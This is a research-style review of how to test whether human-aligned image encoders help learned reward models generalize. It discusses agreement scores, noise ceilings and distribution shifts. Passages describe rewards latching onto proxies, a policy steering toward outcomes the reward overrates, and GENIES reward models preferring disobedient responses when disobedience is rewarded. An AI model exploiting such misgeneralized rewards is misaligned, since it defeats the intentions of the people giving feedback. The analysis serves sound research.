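# Testing whether human-aligned encoders make learned rewards generalize as intended: study designs and evidence

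## What is claimed for human-aligned encoders, and the kinds of evidence for it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by giving it a number, the reward, for what it does. A programmer can write down the reward for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for tidying a kitchen, so developers fit one to human feedback. People compare pairs of outcomes, and a training program looks for a function that gives the preferred outcome the higher number. This learned reward also has to score outcomes that nobody compared, and it may score them badly.

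Many learned rewards are built on an encoder, a network that maps an input such as an image or a sentence to a vector, called its representation. An encoder represents two inputs as similar by giving them nearby vectors. Psychologists collect human judgments of similarity by asking, for instance, which of three pictures is the odd one out. An agreement score is any number that measures how closely an encoder's similarities match such judgments. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) uses the term "human-aligned" for models whose representations match people's.

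Some researchers hold that human-aligned encoders yield rewards that generalize as intended. Such a reward still ranks outcomes as the people who gave the feedback would, even after a distribution shift (a difference between the inputs on which developers fitted the reward and those on which they use it). The idea is plausible, but it combines several claims, and good evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

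### A reward head on a frozen encoder

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, built a compact reward model for robot arms. Two camera images go into DINOv3, an image encoder with 21 million parameters, and a sentence stating the goal goes into a small text encoder. Both encoders are frozen, meaning training doesn't change them. DINOv3 returns 384 numbers for each patch of an image. The trainable part, a small function on top of the encoder called the reward head, reduces these to four numbers per patch and joins them into one list. It then passes the list through a few layers, which are adjusted by the goal sentence, to produce a single score.

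During training, the head scores two situations from the same task. If the better one gets score *a* and the worse one gets score *b*, the penalty is log(1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)/τ)), where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the penalty responds to the difference in scores. The penalty is large when the order is wrong and close to zero when the order is right by a wide margin, so the head learns to rank situations, and the absolute scores mean little. Here the simulator's hand-written rewards determined which situation was better, with no people involved. This limits what the results can show about human feedback, but it lets the experimenters check the head against a known answer.

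Rewording the goal sentence lowered the head's pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs that it orders correctly) by only 0.002. In a harder test, Krack and colleagues took the head, which had been trained on opening drawers, and had it score closing them. Pairwise accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, which is about chance. Much of this drop arises because the head gives graded scores, while the simulator's reward for closing is mostly all-or-nothing and is almost always zero on random motion. On runs by an expert controller, the rank correlation between predicted and true reward fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. The head therefore generalized partly to the new task, but did considerably worse than on the old one. The experiment used only one image encoder, so it can't show whether another would have generalized better, which is the comparison that the case for human-aligned encoders depends on.

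Other studies also fit reward heads on a frozen encoder. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) freezes an encoder trained on robot trajectories from many users, then fits separate heads for clusters of users from their preference labels, because each user's labels are too few and too noisy to train a whole reward model. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a linear head of only 2,048 parameters on a frozen vision-language model. They also found that taking the vectors from an intermediate layer instead of the last one raised benchmark accuracy by 5.8 points. "The encoder" in any of these studies therefore includes a choice of layer, and two layers of the same network can have different agreement scores.

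### Why a mismatch could produce the wrong reward

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, developed the argument as it applies to robots. A person judging a robot's behaviour attends to a few features of the scene and ignores the rest. The robot is trained as if the person's feedback were based on the robot's own features. If the two sets differ, the robot "may recover the wrong reward function".

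One of their examples is a robot carrying a mug of coffee. Suppose its owner wants the mug kept upright and away from her laptop, but the encoder captures tilt and arm speed and nothing about the laptop. She compares recorded runs in which the arm happened to move slowly whenever it kept clear of the laptop, so the head learns to prefer slow runs rather than ones that avoid the laptop. It fits her answers perfectly, but it ranks the routes backwards when the robot moves to a room where the slow route passes over the laptop. More recordings from the old room would not have exposed the error.

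Two things went wrong there, and Bobu and colleagues keep them apart. The encoder lacked a feature that the person used, and it had an irrelevant feature that happened to correlate with the missing one. Their formal measure of alignment penalizes both. Write *r*(*s*) for the robot's vector in situation *s*, *h*(*s*) for the person's, and *d* for the number of dimensions in the robot's vector. Alignment is then

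−min over *F* of Σ ‖*F r*(*s*) − *h*(*s*)‖² − λ*d*,

where *F* is a linear map and λ sets the price of each extra dimension. In words: find the best linear translation from the robot's features into the person's, add up the squared errors that remain over all situations, and charge for size.

An encoder can score poorly on agreement with human similarity judgments even if it contains every feature that a person uses. Suppose an encoder has ten coordinates. Two hold exactly the person's features and vary by about 1 from scene to scene, while the other eight hold texture and lighting and vary by about 3. A linear map can recover the person's features without error, but texture and lighting account for 97% of the squared distance between vectors, so the encoder's choices on an odd-one-out test would often differ from a person's. A reward head can learn to ignore texture and lighting with plenty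 of feedback, but with little feedback it tends to rely on them, because standard training methods favour coordinates that can fit the answers with small weights. Correcting this imbalance is one way that human similarity judgments could help rewards generalize, and the benefit should be largest where feedback is scarce.

There was little direct evidence when Bobu and colleagues surveyed the field. They found few works that measured alignment, and treated those as case studies. In one, features that a person had taught one at a time produced a third of the error that raw observations did, but this advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. This supports the view that good features help and bad ones hinder. However, the features were taught directly, not chosen to match similarity judgments.

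*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a different demonstration. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. She could reach the bakery by cutting through a building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. A program that infers rewards from behaviour, and assumes that Alice plans with the true map, concludes that she prefers fast food. In simulated mazes based on this story, that program assigned high confidence to the wrong reward, while a program that inferred Alice's map and reward together got the reward right. A hundred people who watched the same routes also took into account what the walker knew.

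The paper also bounds the loss from ignoring the person's map. With future rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, the loss can reach γ*R*/(1 − γ)² times the mismatch between the maps, where *R* is the largest reward. If γ is 0.9 and *R* is 1, the best possible total is 10. A mismatch of 0.1, which means that the person's map misplaces 5% of the probability of where a step leads, can then cause a loss of 9 in the worst case.

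This establishes less about encoders than the title suggests. A mismatch in concepts can corrupt an inferred reward, but a more human-like encoder isn't necessarily the fix. The program in these mazes already had the correct map and lacked only a model of Alice's. Making its own representation more like hers would have meant discarding correct information about the unlocked door.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can even attempt to align values. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey that shares several authors with that paper. They argue that matching representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for matching outputs, because systems with different representations can behave alike and systems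 that start out similar can diverge in later processing. They still think representational alignment is worth pursuing, since initial representations constrain what a system will learn to output. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) warns that measures of representational alignment may pick up concepts with little or no bearing on the task.

### Three claims and the decisions that rest on them

The *predictive claim* is that agreement forecasts reward generalization. That is, if the same kind of head is fitted on each of several existing encoders from the same feedback, the encoders with higher agreement scores will tend to give rewards that hold up better after a shift. This claim is enough for a robotics group that has ten encoders and time for robot trials on two. The group doesn't need to know why the score works, as long as its encoders resemble the ones on which the forecast was tested.

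Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide a good example of a purely predictive result in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, though on a related problem that involves no human-aligned encoders. They trained language models toward each of 49 values separately and measured how each training run changed the models' behaviour on 66 values. They then tested whether similarities between values, computed before this training, predicted those changes. For similarities between the models' internal activations, the best methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for similarities between written descriptions of the values. A developer could use the activation-based predictions to decide which side effects to test for first, without knowing what altering the activations would do.

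The *incremental claim* is that agreement with human similarity judgments predicts something that accuracy does not. Accuracy here means how often an encoder, or a head fitted on it, is right about held-out items from the familiar distribution. Labs usually have already measured accuracy, while collecting human similarity judgments costs extra money. Anyone who proposes replacing the accuracy test with an agreement score, or adding an agreement score to it, is relying on the incremental claim.

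Benchmark accuracy can miss differences between heads. Li and colleagues trained two heads on the same frozen model, using separate halves of one pool of altered captions. The heads tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations, that is, statements that the image does not support. An agreement score could not have detected this difference either, because it measures the encoder, which the two heads shared.

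The *causal claim* is that increasing an encoder's agreement with human judgments improves the rewards fitted on it. Everyone who trains encoders toward human judgments to get better rewards relies on this claim, and showing that agreement predicts better rewards is not enough to establish it. Sucholutsky and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list measuring alignment and increasing it as separate research aims.

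Even when alignment with people is related to performance, the evidence can support choosing an aligned encoder without supporting training an encoder to be more aligned. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* reports a U-shaped relation between alignment and learning from a few examples, in which models with very high or very low alignment do better than those in the middle. If rewards followed the same pattern, picking the most aligned encoder would still be sensible, but training an encoder from very low to moderate alignment would make its rewards worse.

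### Terms borrowed from psychological testing

Psychologists faced the same problem with mental tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss four types of validity that a committee of the American Psychological Association had distinguished, each needing its own kind of research. For the most familiar type, they write, researchers give the test, obtain an independent measure of the outcome of interest (the criterion) on the same subjects, and compute a correlation. Here, the subjects are encoders, the test is the agreement score, and the criterion is how well the fitted reward generalizes.

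Predictive validity is how well a score predicts an outcome measured later or elsewhere. Incremental validity is how much adding the score improves a prediction based on measures that are easier to obtain or already established.

Both require the predictor to be independent of the outcome. Criterion contamination occurs when the predictor already contains information taken from the outcome. For example, a researcher might ask people which of two kitchen photographs is more like a third, when the photographs differ mainly in mess, and then test rewards for tidiness on the same photographs. People will judge similarity by mess, so a high correlation would show only that human judgments of tidiness predict human judgments of tidiness. It would not be evidence about similarity judgments in general.

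Convergent and discriminant validity both concern whether the agreement score measures what its name suggests. The score has convergent validity if different ways of measuring agreement, such as odd-one-out choices and numerical ratings of likeness, rank encoders in much the same order. It has discriminant validity if it does not correlate strongly with measures of other things. A score that correlated at 0.95 with the number of parameters, for example, would mostly be measuring model size.

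### How a strong correlation can arise with no effect

An encoder's training data, training objective (the task it was trained on) and scale (roughly, its number of parameters) can each affect its agreement with humans, its accuracy and reward generalization. The disputed causal claim is that agreement also affects reward generalization.

The left-hand boxes are included because several factors shape a system's representations, among which Sucholutsky and colleagues name experience with stimuli, training tasks and architecture. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned an image generator into a reward model and found that larger generators predicted human preferences better on all four of their benchmarks. They also trained an image generator against two reward models that shared their preference data but had different underlying networks. Both rewards eventually failed: one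 pushed up saturation and contrast, and the other tended toward muted colours and stray faces. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining objective and architecture. The two reward models differ in many respects at once, so the comparison cannot establish that explanation, but the result is consistent with the arrows from the left-hand boxes.

A common cause is a factor, such as training data, that raises both the agreement score and reward generalization. It can make the two correlate even if agreement has no effect on generalization. In an invented example with every variable measured in standard deviations, one extra unit of breadth in the training data raises agreement, accuracy and reward generalization by 0.8 each, and independent noise accounts for the remaining variation. When two variables are linked only by a single cause, their correlation is the product of its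 effects on them, so agreement and generalization correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The predictive claim is true in this example, but raising agreement without changing the data would not improve reward generalization.

Controlling for accuracy does not reveal the problem. All three pairwise correlations are 0.64, so among encoders of equal accuracy, agreement and generalization still have a correlation of (0.64 − 0.64²)/(1 − 0.64²), or 0.39. This correlation remains because accuracy and agreement are both noisy indicators of the training data, and together they give more information about the data than accuracy does alone. Accuracy alone accounts for 41% of the variation in generalization, and the two together account for 50%. The incremental claim is therefore also true, even though the causal claim is false.

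If agreement instead raises accuracy by 0.8 and accuracy raises generalization by 0.8, with no common cause, the correlation between agreement and generalization is again 0.64. In this case, raising agreement does improve generalization, because it raises accuracy. But the correlation is zero among encoders of equal accuracy, so an analyst who compared only those encoders could wrongly conclude that agreement has no effect.

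A common cause can also hide an effect. Suppose scale lowers agreement by 0.6 and raises both accuracy and generalization by 0.8, while agreement itself raises generalization by 0.5. The two influences on generalization nearly cancel, so the raw correlation between agreement and generalization is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.02.

| Imagined world | Correlation of agreement with generalization | The same, at equal accuracy | Gain in generalization from raising agreement by one unit |
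|---|---|---|---|
| Training data drive everything | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Agreement works through accuracy | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Scale masks a real effect | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Filling in the last column requires an intervention, because it cannot be inferred from the other two. An intervention deliberately changes an encoder's agreement with humans while holding other factors fixed. This is hard to do because fine-tuning an encoder on human similarity judgments raises its agreement but also trains it further on new images, and either change could affect the reward on its own. The experiment therefore needs a control encoder that gets the same treatment without the information in the human judgments. For example, it could be trained on the same images for the same number of steps, but with the human answers shuffled. If rewards fitted on both encoders improve equally, the human judgments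 did not cause the improvement.

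## Measuring an encoder's agreement with human judgments

All of these designs need an agreement score, but there is no standard one. Two common scores can rank the same encoders in opposite orders, and adjusting the encoders before scoring them can change the order again.

### Two scores and a worked example

Researchers mostly collect similarity judgments by asking people to rate pairs on a numerical scale, to arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together, or to pick the odd one out of three pictures (a triplet). *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel et al., 2022) relied mainly on triplets, which don't require people to use a rating scale in the same way. Its largest source of judgments was THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects, for which 5,301 crowd workers had given 1.46 million odd-one-out answers.

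To get an encoder's answer, write *x*ᵢ for its vector for picture *i* and compute the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs:

*s*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ‖)

In each triplet of pictures, the encoder's odd one out is the picture outside the most similar pair. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets in which this picture matches the person's choice, and random guessing gives one third.

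Ratings and arrangements give a number for every pair, so the usual score for them is a rank correlation. List the human similarities of all *m* pairs and the encoder's similarities of the same pairs, rank both lists, and let *d* be the difference between a pair's two ranks. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)).

Here is an invented example with four items, and therefore six pairs and four triplets.

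| Pair | Human rating (0–10) | Cosine in encoder A | Cosine in encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug, glass | 9 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| laptop, phone | 8 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| glass, phone | 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| mug, phone | 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| glass, laptop | 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| mug, laptop | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Suppose people's answers to the four triplets are consistent with their ratings. Encoder A then matches their answers on all four, and encoder B matches on three. For glass, laptop and phone, people choose the glass as the odd one out, but B places glass and phone closest together, which makes the laptop the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is therefore 100% for A and 75% for B.

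The rank correlation reverses this. A's ranks differ from the human ranks by 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 3. The squared differences sum to 22, so ρ is 1 − 132/210, or 0.37. B only swaps two pairs that are adjacent in the ranking, so its ρ is 0.94. A triplet answer depends only on the closest pair in the triplet, and A gets both close pairs right but reverses the order of the other four. With hundreds of objects the two scores should diverge less, because many triplets contain no close pair and their answers depend on pairs in the middle of the ranking.

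### The noise ceiling

People don't agree very well on the odd one out in THINGS triplets, so matching them on half of the triplets is a better result for an encoder than it sounds. The odd one out is obvious among cat, dog and candelabra, but not among knife, table and candelabra. If 60% of people choose the knife, 25% the table and 15% the candelabra, an encoder that gives one answer can match at most 60% of them. The noise ceiling is the average of these maximums over all triplets.

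The estimated ceiling for the THINGS judgments is 67.22%, based on 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. An encoder with 50% accuracy is therefore about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, got a ceiling of 67.8% by predicting each person's answer from the majority of the others. Whether the majority includes the person's own answer hardly matters with about 30 people per triplet, but it does with five. If five people split three to two, the overall majority matches 60% of them. The leave-one-out figure is 30%, because removing one of the three leaves a tie, which counts as half a match, and removing one of the two leaves a majority that is wrong about that person. Including a person's own answer makes the ceiling too high, but excluding it from a small group makes the ceiling too low, so *Perceived face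 similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) gives both figures as bounds.

The ceiling also depends on what counts as the right answer. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), a study of language models, people choose which of two words is closer to a third, and the majority vote counts as the right answer. Guessing scores 50% on this task, and a model can in principle reach 100% however much the raters disagree, so a score of 60% is a much weaker result here than on individual THINGS answers.

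For numerical ratings, the ceiling follows from reliability, the share of the variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between items. If one rater has reliability *R*₁, the average of *n* raters has

*R*ₙ = *nR*₁ / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*₁),

and a model that had every true value right would correlate with that average at √*R*ₙ. *SCRIBE* (2026), which uses this ceiling for ratings of meaning, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context.

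### Why an unreliable score weakens later correlations

A noise ceiling describes the human answers, but a correlation across encoders depends on whether the score would rank the encoders the same way if someone repeated the study with new triplets and people. Noisy answers can still produce a stable summary, because noise averages out. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), for example, ratings of single traits agreed at 0.865 between random halves of 3.4 million survey sessions, but the matrices of relations among 385 traits agreed at 0.998.

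Write *R*ₐ for the reliability of the agreement score across encoders and *R*ᵧ for that of the measure of reward generalization. If their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*ₐ*R*ᵧ).

Avitan and Golan list the odd-one-out accuracies of 20 vision networks, which average 43% with a standard deviation of about 4 points. An accuracy near 43% has a standard error of 3.5 points if it comes from 200 triplets and 1.6 points if it comes from 1,000. That makes *R*ₐ about 0.57 with 200 triplets and 0.87 with 1,000. Suppose the true correlation with reward generalization is 0.64, and *R*ᵧ is 0.7. The study would then observe about 0.40 with 200 triplets, 0.50 with 1,000, and 0.54 at the very most. (This somewhat overstates the noise, since all encoders face the same triplets and part of the error cancels.)

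Noise in the agreement score matters most when testing whether agreement adds predictive value beyond accuracy. If a lab measures accuracy on 50,000 images but agreement on only 200 triplets, accuracy will tend to look like the better predictor even when the two are equally good.

Knowing how reliable two scores are also helps explain why they disagree. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares metrics of novelty and diversity in generated text. The metrics agree only moderately with each other, but each has a split-half correlation of at least 0.969, so noise can't explain the disagreement and they must measure somewhat different things.

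*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) correlates agreement with human odd-one-out judgments with the metrics in Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that compare networks with brains and behaviour. Odd-one-out agreement correlated less strongly with the other behavioural metrics than with metrics for V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The correlations were quite variable, so the link with V1 may not hold up. Still, this is poor convergent validity for a score meant to capture human concepts.

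### What happens when the analyst fits the encoder first

The accuracies so far use the encoder's vectors unmodified. Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured accuracy after linear probing, which multiplies every vector by a matrix *W* fitted to predict human answers as well as possible. They scored the result on pictures not used in the fitting. Linear probing raises the scores considerably, and it seems a fair way to allow for an encoder that has the right features in the wrong proportions.

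Avitan and Golan tested whether the fitted score can still tell encoders apart. They took 20 vision networks and fitted each to the THINGS answers. A fitted network gives a probability for each answer: for pictures *a*, *b* and *c*, the probability that *a* is the odd one out is

exp(*s*_bc/*T*) / (exp(*s*_ab/*T*) + exp(*s*_ac/*T*) + exp(*s*_bc/*T*)),

where *T* sets how random the answers are. They tuned *T* until the simulated answers were as inconsistent as people's. Then they let one network generate a set of synthetic answers, fitted all 20 to those answers from scratch, and checked which predicted new answers best. If the method works, the network that generated the answers should win.

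They ran 600 such simulations at each of 18 sample sizes. With a few thousand training triplets, the right network scored highest less than 20% of the time. The rate was still below 50% at 100,000 triplets and below 80% at 4.2 million. Guessing would give 5%, so the score is informative, but real studies rarely have millions of answers. With ten more networks, the rate leveled off at only about 70%.

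Flexible fitting causes this because it removes many of the differences that the score is meant to measure. The encoder from the previous section has two coordinates that a person uses and eight for texture and lighting. A fitted *W* can set those eight to zero, which gives the encoder the same score as one that never had them. Rewards learned from the two encoders would still differ when feedback is scarce.

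Fitting also narrowed the range of accuracies among the real networks, from 37–54% to 51–60%. ViT-L/16, a large image classifier, led OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 by six points before fitting but trailed it slightly afterwards. One self-supervised network rose from seventeenth place to fifth.

Fitting also favours some networks over others, because the procedure penalizes a *W* that moves a network far from its original vectors. A network that needed a large move to match people must learn that move again from the synthetic answers, while a rival that started out closer to people has less to learn. Avitan and Golan's regression supports this, since the more fitting had changed a network, the worse it did against rivals on the synthetic answers it had generated. Networks whose fitted vectors spread over many dimensions also did worse. Cutting every network to 500 features did not help, so the number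 of adjustable weights was not the explanation.

How much this weakens the case for human-aligned encoders depends on the claim. The predictive claim requires only that a fitted score forecast reward generalization, which it might still do. The explanatory claim, that encoder X gives better rewards because its representation is more human-like, requires the score to identify the more human-like encoder. Fitted scores often fail at that even when the right answer is among the candidates, and in real comparisons it never is, because none of the networks is a human mind.

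### Does similar representation go with similar behaviour?

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision networks with each other instead of with people. They used eight measures to score how similar each pair's representations were. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's vectors and compared the classifiers' decisions and mistakes to check whether pairs with similar representations also behaved alike. The table gives the average correlations over 20 datasets for five of the measures.

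| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | what remains after rotating one set of vectors onto the other | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) | the two tables of inner products between items | 0.66 |
| RSA (representational similarity analysis) | the rank order of similarities between items | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | how well a regression predicts one network's activations from the other's | 0.30 |
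| CCA (canonical correlation analysis) | the best-correlated directions in the two sets | 0.22 |

The rank correlation in the mug-and-laptop example is a form of RSA, so it belongs to the better-performing group. The measures that allow the most flexible matching did worst, as Avitan and Golan's result would suggest. However, some of the networks had random weights, so a good part of a measure's correlation can come from separating trained networks from untrained ones. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the finer distinctions that a developer choosing among ten good encoders would need.

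Linear CKA did much worse on language models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared the middle layers of two small models and got a CKA of about 0.01 with trained weights but about 0.8 with random weights. He attributes this to a few activations so large that they dominate the score. A measure based on shared nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and about 0.05 for the random ones.

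In his main experiment, he trained a small network for three pairs of models to translate one model's internal state for a question into the corresponding state in the other model. The translated state matched the right question among 20 candidates 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. He then inserted the translated state into the second model while it was writing and checked whether the text moved toward the original question. For one pair, it did so in 23.3% of trials, compared with none when he inserted an unrelated state. He detected no effect for the other two pairs.

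With 30 trials per pair and a corrected *p*-value of 0.047, even the positive result is fragile. The failures might come from the insertion method, since he used one fixed layer and compressed two of the models to save memory. The experiment is weak evidence about similarity in general, but it clearly shows a case where a good match between representations did not guarantee that one could replace the other. This is less of a problem for a reward head, because developers fit it to the encoder it will use. It would be a problem for anyone who relied on a high similarity score to move a fitted head to another encoder.

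### Whose judgments, and of what

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk provided the THINGS answers. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes an early release, from which the collectors dropped 8.65% of the triplets because workers answered too fast, left blanks or favoured one position. Such exclusions raise the noise ceiling, which is one reason two datasets can have different ceilings for the same task.

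Some of the disagreement between people reflects stable individual differences. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) adjusted a model to a new person using 20 of that person's face-similarity triplets, and accuracy on the person's other triplets rose from 58.8% to 65.0%. A ceiling computed across people counts such differences as noise, so an encoder adjusted to a particular user could exceed the ceiling for that user.

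For faces, Higashi found that people differ mainly in how much weight they give the same features, so an average still points in roughly the right direction for most of them. When people rated how much they liked artworks, 28% had the opposite preference from the population on the dimension from abstract to figurative. That share was much smaller when a different group rated the same works.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, inferred from similarity ratings and feature judgments that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. People also wrongly assumed that others shared their own variant. A household robot's reward has to follow its owner's idea of "tidy", which an encoder may match poorly even if it agrees well with average human judgments.

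The choice of items matters just as much. Each THINGS triplet shows three different kinds of object, and the answers cover only about 0.13% of the possible triplets. Most random triplets therefore test broad distinctions, such as animal against tool. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) collects separate answers for broad distinctions, fine distinctions within a category, and category boundaries, with a ceiling for each. A reward for tidying depends on comparing two pictures of the same kitchen, and an encoder that matches human judgments about animals and tools could still do badly at this.

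People's similarity judgments also depend on context. A phone and a mug are alike to someone clearing a desk but quite different to someone looking for a charger. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human similarity is both context-dependent and asymmetric. Cosine similarity is symmetric, and a frozen encoder gives a pair of pictures the same value in every context. The definition of an agreement score should therefore include the wording of the question people were asked.

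### What a study must report about its score

A study should state the exact question people answered, the score expected from guessing, whether the encoder is compared with individual answers or the majority answer, and both bounds of the noise ceiling. It should also say who answered, how many people judged each item, whom the researchers excluded, and how they chose the items. It should report any overlap between these items and those in the reward test, because overlap can contaminate the criterion.

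The choice of encoder layer needs the same care. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, Muttenthaler and colleagues reported the better of two layers. That is reasonable for showing each network at its best, but it uses the human answers twice, once to pick the layer and once to score it. For a study of rewards, the relevant layer is the one that feeds the reward head. Researchers who instead choose a layer by its agreement with human answers should choose it on one set of triplets and score it on another.

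Studies should always report unfitted scores, since these show the relative weight the encoder itself gives each feature. A study that adds fitted scores should also report the size of *W*, the penalty, the amount of fitting data, and the results of a recovery simulation on its own set of encoders. Avitan and Golan's 80% applies to their 20 networks and could be higher or lower for others.

The study should report a margin of error for each encoder and a reliability for the whole ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) is a good model for the margins because it recomputes both the scores and the ceiling in every bootstrap resample and reports 95% intervals. To estimate the reliability, researchers can split the people and the items into halves, score every encoder on each half, and correlate the two lists of scores. If the halves correlate at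 0.80, the formula for averaging raters, with *n* = 2, gives the full score a reliability of 0.89. Readers can then estimate how much noise in the agreement score weakens its correlation with reward generalization.

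## Measuring whether a reward generalizes as intended

A study needs two variables, an agreement score and a measure of how well the fitted reward generalizes. Generalization is hard to measure because a reward can score perfectly on an ordinary accuracy test even when it has learned something nobody intended.

### The mug and the colour red

Suppose people teach a robot to reach a mug by watching pairs of runs and choosing the better run in each pair. The mug is the only red object in the training room. Let *g* be 1 if a run ends at the mug and 0 otherwise, let *c* be 1 if it ends at something red and 0 otherwise, and let the learned reward be *w*₁*g* + *w*₂*c*. In this room *g* and *c* are always equal, so only the sum of the two weights affects the fit. "Reach the mug" (weights 4 and 0), "reach the red object" (0 and 4) and an even mixture (2 and 2) therefore fit people's choices equally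 well.

| Test pair (the person prefers the mug) | Weights 4, 0 | Weights 2, 2 | Weights 0, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red mug or blue bowl | right | right | right |
| blue mug or green bowl | right | right | tie |
| blue mug or red bowl | right | tie | wrong |

Only a blue mug against a red bowl, which puts colour and goal in conflict, gives a different result for each reward.

The encoder can settle which of these rewards the robot learns. Suppose it has one coordinate of size *a* for being a mug and another of size *b* for being red, so that a run's vector is (*ag*, *bc*). All informative training pairs differ in the direction (*a*, *b*), so a head fitted with a penalty on large weights will point that way too. If its weights still sum to 4 after allowing for the sizes of the coordinates, then

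*w*₁ = 4*a*²/(*a*² + *b*²) and *w*₂ = 4*b*²/(*a*² + *b*²).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the weights are 0.4 and 3.6, and the robot prefers the red bowl to the blue mug. Swapping the sizes swaps the weights, and the robot then prefers the blue mug, as intended. As in the earlier example of texture and lighting, human similarity judgments could correct this imbalance if people group household objects mainly by kind.

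However, the owner might have wanted the red object, in which case an encoder that favours kind over colour would generalize wrongly. Her answers in the training room are consistent with either wish, so the experimenter can't work out the correct choice between a blue mug and a red bowl from the training data and has to ask the people who gave the feedback.

### Which inputs to test on

The simplest test holds out a random share of the comparisons, much as the experiment in the next section holds out some of its fifty actions. All three rewards in the example would score 100%. Real data usually contain some exceptions, but these may not do much to distinguish the rewards. If 2% of the pairs compare a blue mug with a red bowl, the colour reward scores 98%, and a few labelling mistakes could hide the difference.

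Li and colleagues, whose reward heads on frozen vision-language models appeared earlier, report a clear failure of this kind of test. They trained a whole model, not only a head, to prefer an image's own caption to a caption from another image. It reached 99% accuracy on such pairs but 55.9% on a benchmark of human preferences, slightly below its score before training. They also tried 540 combinations of training settings for a head. All scored at least 99.5% on familiar pairs, and choosing among them on new data changed benchmark accuracy by only 0.03 points.

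A harder test changes the inputs, for example by moving the robot to a new room or filming it from another angle, while the mug remains the only red thing. This checks whether the encoder still detects the features that the head uses. It can't show whether the head uses the right ones, since a reward based only on the mug's colour would also pass.

To find that out, the experimenter has to break the correlation by painting the mug blue and putting a red bowl beside it.

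Finally, the robot itself can cause a shift. A policy (the part of the system that chooses actions) that learns to get high reward will steer the robot toward outcomes the reward scores too highly. If the room contains a red bowl that an untrained robot almost never touches, a reward based on colour will look accurate on that robot's runs, but after training the robot will usually go to the bowl.

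### GENIES: 69 shifts for reward models

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 distribution shifts for reward models that judge which of two written responses follows an instruction better. Each shift has a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. Many shifts change only the inputs, such as from easy problems to hard ones or from English to Spanish. A reward model built on LLaMA-30B handled these well. After training on Python programming, it chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time.

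Other shifts break a correlation that held in training. In one, the preferred response was always the shorter of the two during training and always the longer in the test. In another, the reward model was trained on ordinary instructions and tested on instructions that mentioned a reward, such as $100, for disobeying. It often preferred the disobedient response. In a third, the test instructions asked for a deliberately wrong answer, and the reward model often preferred the accurate one.

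Clymer and colleagues compared these choices with those of a simple rule that needs no training and picks the response whose text is more predictable to the language model. On the target examples, the reward model agreed with this rule 70% of the time and with the correct answer only 66% of the time. The reward model might have learned the rule from the source data, where good responses tend to be more predictable. If so, reward models trained on data where the rule is more accurate should follow it more closely after training, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that reward models more easily learn features that are common in pretraining text, though they call their evidence weak. If they are right, pretraining determines the sizes *a* and *b* in the mug example.

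They also separate what a model fails to learn from what it could not have learned. Write *S* for accuracy on the target after training on the source, *Z* for the accuracy of the least-surprising-text rule, and *T* for the best accuracy that any of their methods reached when it could train on the target data, with its accidental cues removed where necessary. Their main measure is

(*S* − *Z*)/*T*.

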